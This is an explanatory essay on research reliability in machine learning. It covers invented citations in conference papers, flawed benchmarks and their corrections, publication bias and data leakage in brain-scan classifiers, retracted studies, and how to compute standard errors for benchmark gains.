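GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI-written text and false citations, scanned 4,841 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues) lists 100 references that the company's staff judged to be invented, in at least 51 papers (the table's heading gives 53). Some are obviously fake, such as a paper by "John Doe and Jane Smith" or "Firstname Lastname". One NeurIPS paper contains at least 13 of the 100.

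Other entries are less clear. One refers to a real paper but leaves out two of its authors, adds another and names the wrong conference. A language model may well have made these errors, but a tired student could also have made them. GPTZero also has a commercial interest in finding many invented references. Goldman (2026) reports in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* that, according to the company, ICLR has since hired it to check submissions. Its list is still fairly good evidence because it quotes each reference and anyone can look for the paper, though the total is less reliable than the individual cases.

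The NeurIPS board told Goldman that even if 1.1% of the papers had incorrect references, their content was "not necessarily invalidated". For example, an author might have given a language model a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference. The board said that working out the implications would take much more effort. It announced no revocations in its statement, although the conference's policy allows them for unchecked references.

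The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the leading conference on language processing, was much stricter. While checking the final versions of papers accepted for its 2026 conference, ACL found over 100 that cited literature that didn't exist. An automated system flagged the references, and senior organisers confirmed that they were fake. ACL rejected all of these papers, although they had passed peer review. It later required the authors to resubmit through the normal process.

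ACL could still stop publication, while NeurIPS would have had to withdraw about 50 published papers on evidence that an outside company had gathered. ACL also viewed the offence differently, holding that an invented reference compromises the integrity of the entire document, whatever the experiments found.

*A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* (ICLR, 2026) describes a similar policy, which the conference applied before accepting any papers. Its checking software raised many false alarms, for instance when authors had translated a foreign paper's title into English. At least three people therefore checked each flagged paper before the conference could reject it, and authors could appeal. Any conference that adopts the policy should also adopt the human checks and appeals, because the penalty is severe and the software is often wrong.

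An invented reference shows that none of the authors checked it, but not that they invented the results or measured them badly. How much it matters depends on what the reference is for. If it supports an introductory remark that many people have worked on a topic, deleting it doesn't affect the findings. If it is the source of a baseline score in a table, the claimed gain has no verified baseline, and if a proof uses a theorem from it, the proof is incomplete.

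Invented references could plausibly also be a sign of wider carelessness, but neither ACL nor GPTZero tested whether these papers had more experimental errors than others. A meta-analyst could treat such a paper as INSPECT-SR treats a trial that raises "some concerns", by tracing any number that comes from another paper, asking for the code, and reporting the pooled result with and without the paper.

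Rejecting these papers removes results from the literature, but it isn't publication bias in itself, because the conference didn't reject them for their results. It would shift the average reported gain only if authors who don't check their references also tend to report unusually large or small gains.

### When the benchmark is wrong

A paper can report its score accurately and still be wrong because the benchmark is faulty. This kind of error doesn't imply misconduct. Fixing the benchmark and identifying the affected results is a better remedy than retracting papers one at a time, because the fault affects every paper that used the benchmark.

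SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real programming problems. A model writes a fix for each one, and automated tests check whether the fix works. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that the audit found tests that reject correct solutions in at least 59.4% of these problems. It also found that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems.

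The 59.4% is a share of only the problems that OpenAI picked because models struggled with them, and comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. A programmer who solved all 500 correctly could score as low as 84%. To score higher, a model has to pass faulty tests, either by luck or through earlier exposure to the problem.

Bad tests lower scores and leakage raises them, by amounts that probably differ between models, so no single adjustment can repair the published scores. The audit affects all of these scores, but it couldn't supply replacements because it covered only 138 problems and didn't measure how much each model gained from leakage. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed". The old scores remain in the papers that reported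 them.

Epoch also had to correct its own benchmark, FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In June 2026 it released a second version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. Tier 4, the hardest level, went from 50 problems to 43. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best Tier 4 score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025, and that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, has scored 97.6% on the corrected set.

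These two scores come from different sets of problems, so the difference between them isn't an exact measure of progress. But the errors can't explain much of that difference. Even if 42% of Tier 4 problems had errors, and every error was a wrong answer in the answer key, a model that scored 5% would have solved about 9%.

Wrong answer keys lower the scores of good models by more points than those of weak ones. If a fifth of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, a model that can solve 5% of the problems scores 4% and one that can solve 60% scores 48%, so the true gap of 55 points shrinks to 44. A meta-analysis of gains on the faulty version would underestimate the larger improvements most, in absolute terms. Correcting the scores properly requires marking the saved answers again or running the old models on the corrected version. Neither is possible if nobody kept the answers and the developer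 has switched the model off. Without such a correction, scores from the faulty and corrected versions shouldn't be averaged together.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has corrected its estimates of models' "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. In March, METR published *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, and a fix that month lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, which could reduce the Opus 4.5 estimate to as little as 256 minutes.

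A fault in the analysis is easier to fix than a fault in the tasks, because the raw results are still good. METR revised its estimates, but blog posts and papers that had quoted the January figures still contain the old numbers. Trends calculated from those figures also need to be rechecked. The two Claude models came out nine months apart, and on the January figures, the horizon doubled about every 113 days between them. If the fix lowered the later model's estimate by the full 20% and left the earlier one unchanged, the doubling time would be about 130 days. That is still fast growth, but the difference would noticeably change an extrapolation several years ahead.

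### A track for refutations

Benchmarks at least have owners who can issue a new version. When an outsider finds a mistake in somebody else's paper, there is often no good place to report it. Schaeffer and colleagues give several examples:

- A paper proposed a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training, and reported that it beat the usual one. Another researcher found that the authors had tuned the usual one badly. He described this on Twitter and never wrote it up, because he thought the field wouldn't value the publication.
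- A 2021 study re-examined more than 16 prominent papers on deep reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. It concluded that many of the new algorithms were not the improvements that their authors had claimed. Some of the papers were six years old by then.
- The online journal *Distill* published a critique of a well-known paper on images that fool classifiers. The critique has about 2% as many citations as the paper.

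Schaeffer and colleagues propose that NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR each open a "Refutations and Critiques" track. Reviewers would judge whether a critique is rigorous, constructive, and aimed at something central to an influential paper. The criticised authors could respond during the review, and the conference would link the published critique to the original paper. As a precedent, Schaeffer and colleagues cite the datasets and benchmarks track that NeurIPS created in 2021 after deciding that its main track gave people too little incentive to work on them. They also released a sample submission, which reanalyses a text-generation method called min-p.

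The word "refutations" was chosen over "reproducibility" because some results can be reproduced but still don't support the paper's conclusions. For example, several papers predicted that language models would deteriorate as they trained on the output of earlier models. The experiments were sound, but they discarded all human-written text at each step. When other researchers kept the original data and added the new text to it, the deterioration mostly went away.

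One objection is that the main tracks already accept good critiques, and the reinforcement learning study won an award. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that reviewers are often indifferent to a paper that corrects an older one, and that some have ties to the work it criticizes. They admit that much of their evidence is anecdotal. An award for one critique doesn't show how many others were rejected, and rejected critiques, like other unpublished studies, are hard to count.

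The track could also attract petty or hostile submissions, perhaps in coordinated campaigns against highly cited authors. Clear criteria and a right of reply would help, but they would make more work for reviewers, whom Schaeffer and colleagues themselves describe as overstretched.

Refutations can be wrong too. One team reported that a defence against manipulated images didn't work, then found errors in its own experiments and had to revise its claims. The proposal's solution is stricter review, with the original authors taking part and several rounds of discussion if necessary. This is probably the best available solution, but it weakens the proposal's argument that conference reviewers don't have time to find deep flaws, because a critique may be as hard to check as the paper it attacks.

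A track for refutations could also create a publication bias of its own. If researchers recheck 100 papers and find that 20 are wrong, the 20 refutations would be more likely to be published than the 80 confirmations, especially as reviewers under the proposal would be asked to reward critiques that overturn widely held beliefs. Someone who read only the track couldn't tell whether 20% or 90% of the rechecked papers were wrong. Researchers would also have an incentive to keep trying analyses until one contradicts the original result. Schaeffer and colleagues welcome reproducibility studies, but they don't say how the track would treat a check that found nothing wrong. A conference could avoid much of the problem by accepting plans for a check before anyone knows the result.

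Linking a critique to the paper it criticises would be useful even without a new track. It would take little work, and a meta-analyst could find the critique from the paper's page instead of searching old Twitter threads.

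## Do published classifier accuracies show publication bias?

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as brain scans of people with and without schizophrenia. Its accuracy is the share of cases it sorts correctly. In published studies of brain disorders, accuracy tends to fall as the number of participants rises, although more data shouldn't make a properly trained classifier worse. Publication bias probably contributes to this pattern, but leakage would also produce it, and so would small studies that recruit patients who are easier to classify. Accuracy and sample size alone don't distinguish these causes.

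*Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* (Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha, 2024) lists 31 studies that used brain scans to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. The average reported accuracy falls as sample size grows, from about 94% in the ten studies with fewer than 50 participants to 90% in the 13 with 50 to 199 and 84% in the eight larger ones.

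Research on psychosis has the same problem. *Using Machine Learning and Structural Neuroimaging to Detect First Episode Psychosis* reports correlations of −0.41 between sample size and accuracy in studies of established schizophrenia and −0.59 in studies of first episodes (after excluding one outlier). Its funnel plot was also significantly asymmetric. The plot measured precision by sample size, which avoids the arithmetical link between results and their standard errors that is strong for raw accuracies. In a test on 50 people, an accuracy of 60% has a standard error of 6.9 points and an accuracy of 95% has one of 3.1 points, so a plot based on standard errors would make the highest accuracies look the most precise.

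Samples are small mostly because each participant takes a long time to test. According to *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, testing one autistic adult may take 1.5 to 4 hours of an experimenter's time and 3.5 to 6 hours of the participant's.

### Working back to the learning curve

Saidi and colleagues tried to estimate how accurate these classifiers would be without the inflation. They start from a learning curve, which gives the accuracy that a method truly reaches with data from n people:

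true accuracy = A + αn^β

Accuracy approaches A as the data grow. Both α and β are negative, so αn^β lowers accuracy by an amount that shrinks with more data. In one of their simulations, A is 0.78, α is −1.24 and β is −0.76. The true accuracy is then 0.67 with 25 people, 0.74 with 100 and 0.77 with 1,000.

They add ζ/√n for overfitting to the test set. A team that adjusts its model many times, checking each version on the same test data, ends up with a model that partly fits the quirks of those data. Results also vary by chance, with a standard deviation of σ = c/√n. Finally, a team publishes only if its accuracy exceeds a threshold γ, which is lower for larger studies. The average published accuracy is therefore

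A + αn^β + ζ/√n + σ × φ(z) / [1 − Φ(z)]

where z is the distance from the inflated average (the first three terms) up to the threshold, in standard deviations. The last term is the same correction that applied to drug trials published only when significant. This table uses the simulation's values (ζ = 0.45 and c = 0.50) with invented thresholds:

| People | True accuracy | With overfitting | Threshold | Average published accuracy |
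|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

True accuracy rises with sample size while published accuracy falls, so an ordinary regression line through the published results would slope the wrong way. Saidi and colleagues therefore use truncated regression, which accounts for the missing results below the publication threshold. They search numerically for the values of A, α, β, ζ and c that best reproduce both the average and the spread of the published accuracies. The real threshold is unknown, so they use the lowest accuracy reported at neighbouring sample sizes. Dropping the last two terms of the fitted formula leaves the learning curve.

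Even if this recovers the curve, it may not show how much of the inflation is publication bias. If the threshold is always one standard deviation above the inflated average, the selection and overfitting terms both shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so the average accuracies can be used to estimate only their sum. The spread of the results could separate the two terms, because cutting off the low results narrows it. But estimating the spread takes several studies of the same size, and the 31 Alzheimer's studies have 25 different sample sizes, 20 of which occur only once.

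### Three experiments

In the first experiment, Saidi and colleagues simulated 100 teams at each of several sample sizes from 20 to 1,000, generating the accuracies with their own formula. They hid the results below the threshold, and the method closely recovered the true curve from the rest. This shows the calculation works when its assumptions hold, and similar simulations show the same for selection models.

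In a second, harder experiment, twenty simulated teams trained real classifiers on artificial data with ten features (measurements that a classifier can use). Each team chose its features using all the data before setting aside 30% for testing, which is a common mistake. The teams reported only accuracies above a threshold. Saidi and colleagues obtained the true curves by training classifiers properly at increasing sample sizes and averaging 100 repetitions. The recovered curves again agreed closely with the true ones. This is better evidence than the first experiment because the overfitting came from an actual error instead of the formula, though the simulation still contained only one kind of error and a strict threshold.

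For the third experiment, they applied the method to published studies of several disorders and looked for later, larger studies to check the results. The table adds the plain average of the published accuracies, calculated from the lists in the preprint:

| Disorder (brain scans) | Plain average | Corrected limit, A (95% interval) | Later study | Its sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.90 | 0.88 (0.84 to 0.96) | 0.91 | 85,721 |
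| Schizophrenia | 0.80 | 0.73 (0.70 to 0.81) | 0.80 | 1,100 |
| Autism | 0.87 | 0.87 (0.80 to 0.93) | 0.75 | 1,026 |
| ADHD | 0.76 | 0.59 (0.50 to 0.68) | None given | None given |

The later results for Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia fall inside the intervals, which Saidi and colleagues present as support for the method. But the plain average was closer to the later result than the corrected figure was for both disorders, and no worse for autism, so these comparisons give no reason to prefer the corrected figures. They also don't show that the published accuracies weren't inflated. Most of the studies were small, so without inflation their average should be below the limit, and the later studies may be inflated too.

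The correction was largest for ADHD (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder). The interval starts at 0.50, which is the accuracy of a coin toss with equal groups and the lowest value the method allows. A large study would be most informative here, but one of the four existing studies with more than 700 people is puzzling. Its classifier reached 0.90 on 1,177 people, while the other three studies reported 0.54, 0.55 and 0.67.

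### The estimate that missed

The autism result was 12 points below the corrected limit and outside the interval. Saidi and colleagues suggest that the later study's classifier could be improved. This is possible, since A is an upper limit that a particular classifier may not reach. But a shortage of data is unlikely to be the reason, because on the two learning curves they feature in their first experiment, a classifier trained on 1,026 people is within 1.5 points of its limit. A poor choice of method might explain the gap, but the same could be said of any large study that fell short, so the estimate could never be shown to be wrong.

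The estimate is more likely to be too high. The corrected limit is the same as the plain average, and it is based on only 17 studies. The largest, with 640 people, reported 0.90, which pulls the limit up. Saidi and colleagues also estimated a limit of 0.72 (interval 0.65 to 0.77) for autism studies that used a mixture of data types. The later result of 0.75 fits that estimate well, although the two kinds of data may not be equally informative.

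In the version published in the journal *Patterns*, Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2025) acknowledge further weaknesses. The method assumes that editors and authors apply a strict threshold, which real ones don't. To make the data fit this assumption, it discards as outliers the studies with the lowest accuracies for their size, about a tenth of the total. Those studies are evidence that poor results sometimes get published, so discarding them removes evidence against the model. The correction also assumes that overfitting shrinks as samples grow, but some kinds of leakage don't.

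### Chance, easier patients and leakage

*Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression* describes how much chance alone can change measured accuracy. The team had brain scans of 1,868 people, some with major depression and some healthy, and a classifier trained on the full dataset was 61% accurate. When they drew small samples from the same people, accuracy reached 95% in some samples of 20 and 75% in some samples of 100. An accuracy of 61% has a standard error of 11 points when the test set has 20 people and 5 points when it has 100, so some accuracies will be this high if many samples are drawn.

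Those were the highest accuracies, and other small samples would have given results well below 61%. Chance would therefore raise the average accuracy of small studies only if the low results went unpublished. The team also found that protecting against the problem requires a large test set, not just a large dataset. A study of 1,000 people that tests its classifier on only 20 of them still has an 11-point standard error.

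Schnack and Kahn (2016), in *Detecting Neuroimaging Biomarkers for Psychiatric Disorders*, propose a different cause. In schizophrenia research, small studies can exceed 90% accuracy, but the best result falls steadily once studies have more than 50 people per group, and is below 70% for those with more than 150. Schnack and Kahn suspect that patients in small studies are more alike, because a small study can easily apply strict entry criteria and recruit people who live nearby, while a large one has to relax its criteria and recruit more widely. *Machine learning classification of ADHD and HC by multimodal serotonergic data* adds that large studies usually combine several centres, whose equipment and procedures differ slightly.

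If this is right, a small study's accuracy may be correct for its own patients, and the pattern could arise without any unpublished studies. A doctor would still be wrong to expect that accuracy in an ordinary clinic. The explanation probably isn't complete, because the later schizophrenia study reached 0.80 with 1,100 people. Researchers could test it by applying a small study's entry criteria to a large dataset. If accuracy is higher among the patients who qualify than in both the full dataset and random subsets of the same size, patient selection explains at least some of the pattern.

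Leakage is easier to prove when the code and data are available, because others can fix the mistake and rerun the analysis. *Multimodal Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)*, a systematic review, found that most studies had fewer than 100 participants and that researchers frequently chose features on the full dataset before splitting it. This leakage inflates accuracy most in small studies, because chance differences between groups are larger with fewer people. Reported accuracy would therefore fall as sample size grows even if every study were published.

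Other leakage inflates accuracy just as much in large samples. Suppose a program predicts which patients have diabetes, and one of its inputs is whether they take insulin. Its accuracy will be too high whether it learns from 50 patients or 50,000. Truncated regression would count this inflation as part of the limit, A, and a plot of accuracy against sample size would show no sign of it.

### How common is leakage?

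The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reported in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023) that leakage affected 294 papers across 17 fields. Princeton University keeps a running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, which by May 2024 included 41 papers from 30 fields that had found errors caused by leakage in a total of 648 papers.

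These figures can't be read as an error rate because the list includes only papers that found something wrong. A field in which somebody checked 100 studies and found no leakage wouldn't appear. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore call their count a lower bound, not a systematic sample, in their preprint *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022). The increase from 294 to 648 may also be due only to more people checking. The list is still strong evidence that leakage is a serious alternative explanation to publication bias, because leakage has been found in so many unrelated fields.

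Leakage and publication bias can also reinforce each other. If ten teams study the same question and only the two with leakage get impressive accuracies, their papers are the most likely to be published.

### The classifier of suicidal thoughts

In 2017, Marcel Just and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that they could identify young people with suicidal thoughts from brain scans. Participants thought about 30 words while in the scanner. The classifier was correct for 31 of 34 people (91%), half of whom had suicidal thoughts. To classify each person, the team used a model trained on the other 33.

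Leave-one-out testing is fair only if the person left out has no influence on the classifier. Verstynen and Kording (2023), in *Overfitting to 'predict' suicidal ideation*, found that the choice of features probably broke this rule. The final classifier used only six of the 30 words and five of about 25 brain regions, and the study's team appeared to have chosen them for how well they separated these same 34 people.

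There are about 12 billion ways to choose six words from 30, two regions from a group of 11 and three from a group of 14. Guessing by coin toss would get at least 31 of 34 right about once in 2.6 million attempts. If each combination were an independent attempt, about 4,500 would do that well. The combinations overlap, and a stepwise search tries only a small fraction of them, but it moves towards those that look best.

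Verstynen and Kording reran the analysis with the team's data and the code it had shared:

| Words | Regions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The original six | The original five | 91% |
| All | The original five | 59% |
| The original six | All | 65% |
| All | All | 41% |
| Chosen by a new stepwise search | Chosen by a new stepwise search | 32% |

Only the version with all words and all regions avoids circular selection. It classified 14 of the 34 people correctly, which is worse than guessing, but with so few people it is within about one standard error of 50%. The new search chose one word and two regions, and only one of those regions was in the original set.

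The code Just's team shared did not include the exact steps for choosing features, so Verstynen and Kording couldn't repeat them precisely. According to Retraction Watch's *High-profile paper that used AI to identify suicide risk from brain scans* (2023), Just's team confirmed while preparing a reply that their method was flawed and had overestimated the accuracy, because they had tuned the features to that particular dataset. They retracted the paper in April 2023 and said they would test the idea again on new data. The retraction doesn't show that brain scans contain no information about suicidal thoughts, and a sample of 34 people is hardly enough to settle that question either way.

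The correction took a long time. Researchers on Twitter questioned the small sample soon after publication, and a group that included the neuroscientist Simon Eickhoff published a formal critique in 2021. Verstynen and Kording submitted theirs in the summer of 2020 and waited about two and a half years for a decision. Eickhoff would have preferred to keep the paper published alongside the critiques. The retraction is more useful to a meta-analyst because a routine search will find it.

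The paper's review history also shows why publication bias is hard to identify in a single case. Retraction Watch's *How a now-retracted study got published in the first place* (2023) reports that the reviewers recommended rejection overall, and that one asked for a replication with new participants. The chief editor initially agreed with them, then accepted the paper with changes to the text but no new data. A striking result may have swayed the editor, but the documents don't include a reason for the decision, and the journal declined to discuss it.

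### The cancer microbiome

The other classifier was also retracted, despite its large sample. In *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (2020), published in *Nature*, a team led by Rob Knight of the University of California San Diego searched 18,116 samples from patients with 33 types of cancer for genetic material from microbes. The team reported that most major cancers had distinctive microbial signatures. Classifiers based on these signatures seemed to tell cancers apart extremely well, which raised hopes of a blood test.

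Gihawi and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (2023) and found that most of the genetic sequences the original team had identified as bacterial were human. They also found that the step that adjusted the raw counts to make samples from different laboratories comparable gave each type of cancer its own artificial pattern, even for microbes that nobody had detected.

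As a simplified example, suppose a microbe is not detected in any sample, so its count is always zero. If the adjustment turns those zeros into 3.1 for breast cancer and 2.4 for every other cancer, a classifier can identify breast cancer perfectly from the adjusted values. Testing on held-out samples doesn't help if they went through the same adjustment, because they carry the same artificial pattern, and neither does adding more samples. In a funnel plot, this study would have looked like the most trustworthy result in the field.

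The journal retracted the paper on 26 June 2024. By then it had been cited 610 times and had been central to the founding of a company, Micronoma, according to Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA* (2024). Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science* reports that Knight accepted that the retraction was warranted but maintained that the main conclusions were true. He could still be right that some cancers have microbial signatures, but these classifiers are no longer evidence for this.

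Gihawi and colleagues estimated that the faulty data had affected more than a dozen later studies. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin had used the data to predict patients' prognosis and response to drugs, and they reanalysed their work after the *Nature* retraction. They report in their *Retraction Note* that they couldn't reproduce their original results with an updated method, and they retracted that paper too. A meta-analyst who removed only the *Nature* paper would keep any others that had inherited its errors, and might count several of those studies as independent confirmation.

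## Can publication-bias tests audit gains claimed on benchmarks?

Publication-bias tests can't yet audit benchmark gains well. Papers often omit the standard error of the gain, and many share the same test questions and baselines, so their results aren't independent. The usual tests look for signs that results were selected for reaching P < 0.05, but a new method mainly needs to beat the baseline's score to be published. The tests would also miss a badly tuned baseline, because the gain over it can be statistically significant and still misleading. Nobody appears to have published a funnel plot, selection model or z-curve of benchmark gains. Researchers have learned more by rerunning the methods under equal conditions.

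### How much evidence is there that failures go unpublished?

*A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster, 2013) examined papers on classification from seven journals in machine learning, statistics and bioinformatics. Of those published between 2010 and 2012, 43 introduced a new method and compared it with others on real data. None reached a negative conclusion about its own method. Another 12 only compared existing methods, and five of those named no clear winner.

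This survey describes what the journals published. It can't show how many methods failed, because researchers may also keep improving a method until it works. Boulesteix, Stierle and Hapfelmeier (2015), in *Publication Bias in Methodological Computational Research*, looked for the failures. They focused on whether random forests, a popular type of classifier, can reveal which pairs of variables act jointly, because many colleagues seemed to have tried this. They emailed 67 researchers and got 28 replies, 24 of which answered at least one question. Many of these researchers had tried their own ideas, with varying success.

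The 2015 paper explains why unpublished failures are hard to count, but doesn't give a number. A team may drop an idea after a few bad results, and it isn't clear whether that counts as a study. A failure may also appear as a paragraph in a paper about something else. Because some ideas deserve to stay unpublished, the paper proposes that publication bias exists if a successful study is more likely to be published than an unsuccessful one that was equally sensible and well designed.

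Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021), in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, have better data, though on a slightly different question. They found 19 pairs of methods for cleaning data from a chip that measures chemical marks on DNA, where each pair had been compared both in the paper introducing the newer method and in later work by other people. The newer method won 18 of the 19 comparisons (95%) in the papers that introduced it. In later papers by people who had developed neither method, it won 64% of 77 comparisons, with ties counting as half. New methods were therefore better on average, but much less reliably than the papers introducing them reported.

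That gap could come from unpublished failures, selective reporting, or authors knowing their own method better than its rivals. Buchka and colleagues didn't measure the size of the differences or search the literature systematically, and the person extracting the results could see which paper each result came from.

Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) argue in *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* that the field neglects failed methods. Reviewers find it hard to judge a paper's worth, so they rely on its score, and researchers abandon whatever doesn't beat the best existing method. Other teams then waste time and computing power on the same dead ends. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from a position paper with no counts of its own. They also acknowledge that reviewers have rejected some of their own work for lacking competitive results. They cite an analysis of Kaggle,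 a website that hosts machine learning competitions, which found that in several contests the winners' gains were smaller than the noise in the evaluation. That is evidence that some wins are luck, but it doesn't show that failed methods go unreported.

Researchers have measured how one-sided the published record is in at least a few areas of the field, but the number of unpublished failures is open to debate.

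### The standard error of a benchmark gain

Most of the tests need a standard error for every result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how to get one by treating a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, has 1,319 test questions. For a model that gets 80% of them right, the standard error of its score is √(0.8 × 0.2/1,319), or 1.10 percentage points.

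A gain involves two models, A and B, that answered the same questions. They tend to find the same ones hard, which removes some of the noise from the comparison:

SE of the gain = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

Here r is the correlation between the two models' per-question results. If both models score near 80% and r is 0.5, the last term cancels one of the squared terms, and the standard error of the gain is also 1.10 points. Without the last term, it would be 1.56 points. A gain of 2.5 points has a P value of 0.02 with the first standard error and 0.11 with the second.

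A meta-analyst who has only the two scores and the number of questions can calculate SE_A and SE_B but has to guess r. The standard error of the difference would be 1.30 points if r were 0.3 and 0.85 if r were 0.7. This range is tolerable, so missing error bars can be partly reconstructed on a benchmark of this size.

Some benchmarks need a further correction because their questions come in related groups. Reading tests ask several questions about each passage, and translated tests repeat each question in several languages. When Miller allowed for these groups in results from real models, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 on DROP, a reading benchmark, and from 0.86 to 1.62 on a multilingual mathematics benchmark. Ignoring the groups would give the DROP result about nine times the weight it should have in a meta-analysis.

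Small benchmarks cause a different problem. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the usual standard-error formula for large samples, but in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated benchmarks with 100 questions and found that the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. That error is modest, but the formula fails completely if a model gets everything right, because the standard error is then zero and an inverse-variance meta-analysis would give that result infinite weight. For a model that solves 30 problems out of 30, the Bayesian interval they recommend runs from about 89% to 99.9%. They agree that the usual formula works for benchmarks with thousands of questions.

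These formulas leave out the variation between training seeds, which only repeated training runs can measure.

### How often do papers report uncertainty?

There is no good current figure for how many papers claiming benchmark gains report statistical uncertainty. Miller wrote in 2024 that error bars were "noticeably absent" from question-and-answer benchmarks, and named Meta's report on its Llama 3 models as a recent exception. The same year, Anka Reuel and colleagues assessed 24 AI benchmarks in *BetterBench* and found that most didn't report the statistical significance of their results.

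Such a count should be possible, because NeurIPS has authors fill in a checklist that covers whether a paper reports error bars or other information about statistical significance, at least for the experiments behind its main claims. Papers print the checklist at the end, as *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) does, so somebody could tally the answers, though they would still have to check that the answers are right. Under the guidelines, which *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) reproduces, authors should state which source of variation an error bar covers and whether it is a standard deviation or a standard error. Over ten runs, the standard deviation is 3.2 times the standard error, so a meta-analyst who mistook one for the other would get that study's weight wrong by a factor of ten.

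*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) lists how 21 openly available models were originally scored on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. Developers averaged at least ten runs, the paper's minimum, for 12 of the models. They averaged four or five runs for another five models and used a single run for three. The number is missing for the last model. The single runs are easier to justify because those developers had set the model to pick its likeliest word every time, so a second run would have given nearly the same answers.

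### Shared questions and shared baselines

Drug trials usually recruit different patients, but twenty papers that use GSM8K all test their models on the same 1,319 questions. If those questions happen to suit a particular kind of method, all twenty papers will overrate it.

Papers also share baselines, often by copying an earlier paper's score. Suppose 20 teams each run their own method once and compare it with the same published baseline score. Every score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. If the 20 gains were independent, their average would have a standard error of 0.25. But if the baseline score is a point too low by chance, all 20 gains are a point too high, so the true standard error is 0.82, more than three times as large.

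The shared questions cause another difficulty for funnel plots and Egger's test, which compare precise studies with imprecise ones. On a single benchmark, all papers have nearly the same precision because they use the same number of questions. With 20 papers near 80% on GSM8K, the points of the funnel plot would lie almost on a horizontal line, and PET and PEESE would have almost no variation in precision to extrapolate from.

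Combining several benchmarks would spread the points out, but benchmarks that differ in size can also differ in difficulty. AIME'24 has 30 problems, MLE-bench (a set of data-science competitions) has 75, and SWE-bench Verified has 500. A large gain on AIME'24 and a small one on GSM8K may only mean that the harder test left more room for improvement. Within a single benchmark, the room for improvement shrinks as models improve, and the standard error can shrink too. At 50% accuracy on GSM8K, the standard error of a score is 1.38 points and a new method can gain up to 50 points. At 95%, the standard error is 0.60 points and the largest possible gain is 5. Early papers would therefore report larger gains with larger standard errors, the same pattern that publication bias produces, even if every result were published.

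Most methods of meta-analysis also assume that the studies address the same question. Papers that claim benchmark gains each test their own new method, so pooling their results would give an average gain across different methods. That average could still be useful, for instance to estimate how much the field overstates its progress, but it may not be close to the gain from any particular method.

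### What would a threshold at zero look like?

Selection models of drug trials usually assume that the chance of publication changes at a threshold of P = 0.05. Machine learning papers put the highest score in bold without necessarily testing whether the gain is statistically significant, so the obvious threshold for them is a gain of zero.

Suppose a method has no real effect and its measured gain has a standard error of 1.1 points. It will beat the baseline by luck half the time, and if only those results are published, the average published gain will be 0.88 points. If journals required statistical significance, the average would be 2.6 points, but only one attempt in 40 would be published. Publishing any gain over the baseline therefore exaggerates each gain less than requiring significance does, but it lets in many more useless methods.

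Because many published gains are non-significant, a selection model whose only step is at P = 0.05 would probably indicate that little is missing. The analyst can instead put the step at a gain of zero. But if losing methods are rarely published, the analyst has to estimate their number from the shape of the distribution above zero, and that estimate depends heavily on assuming that the whole distribution is normal.

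A sharp drop in the number of results below zero would show that losing results are missing from the record. Bunching just above zero would also suggest that teams who narrowly lost had kept adjusting until they narrowly won. Of 1,000 methods with no real gain and the standard error above, about 175 would score between 0 and 0.5 points above the baseline and 143 between 0.5 and 1, so some decline is normal. If every team that fell up to half a point short had adjusted its way into the first group, that group would contain about 350 results, which would stand out. The plot couldn't show whether those teams had tuned their own method more or the baseline less. The plot also needs a large benchmark, since one question on AIME'24 is worth 3.3 points.

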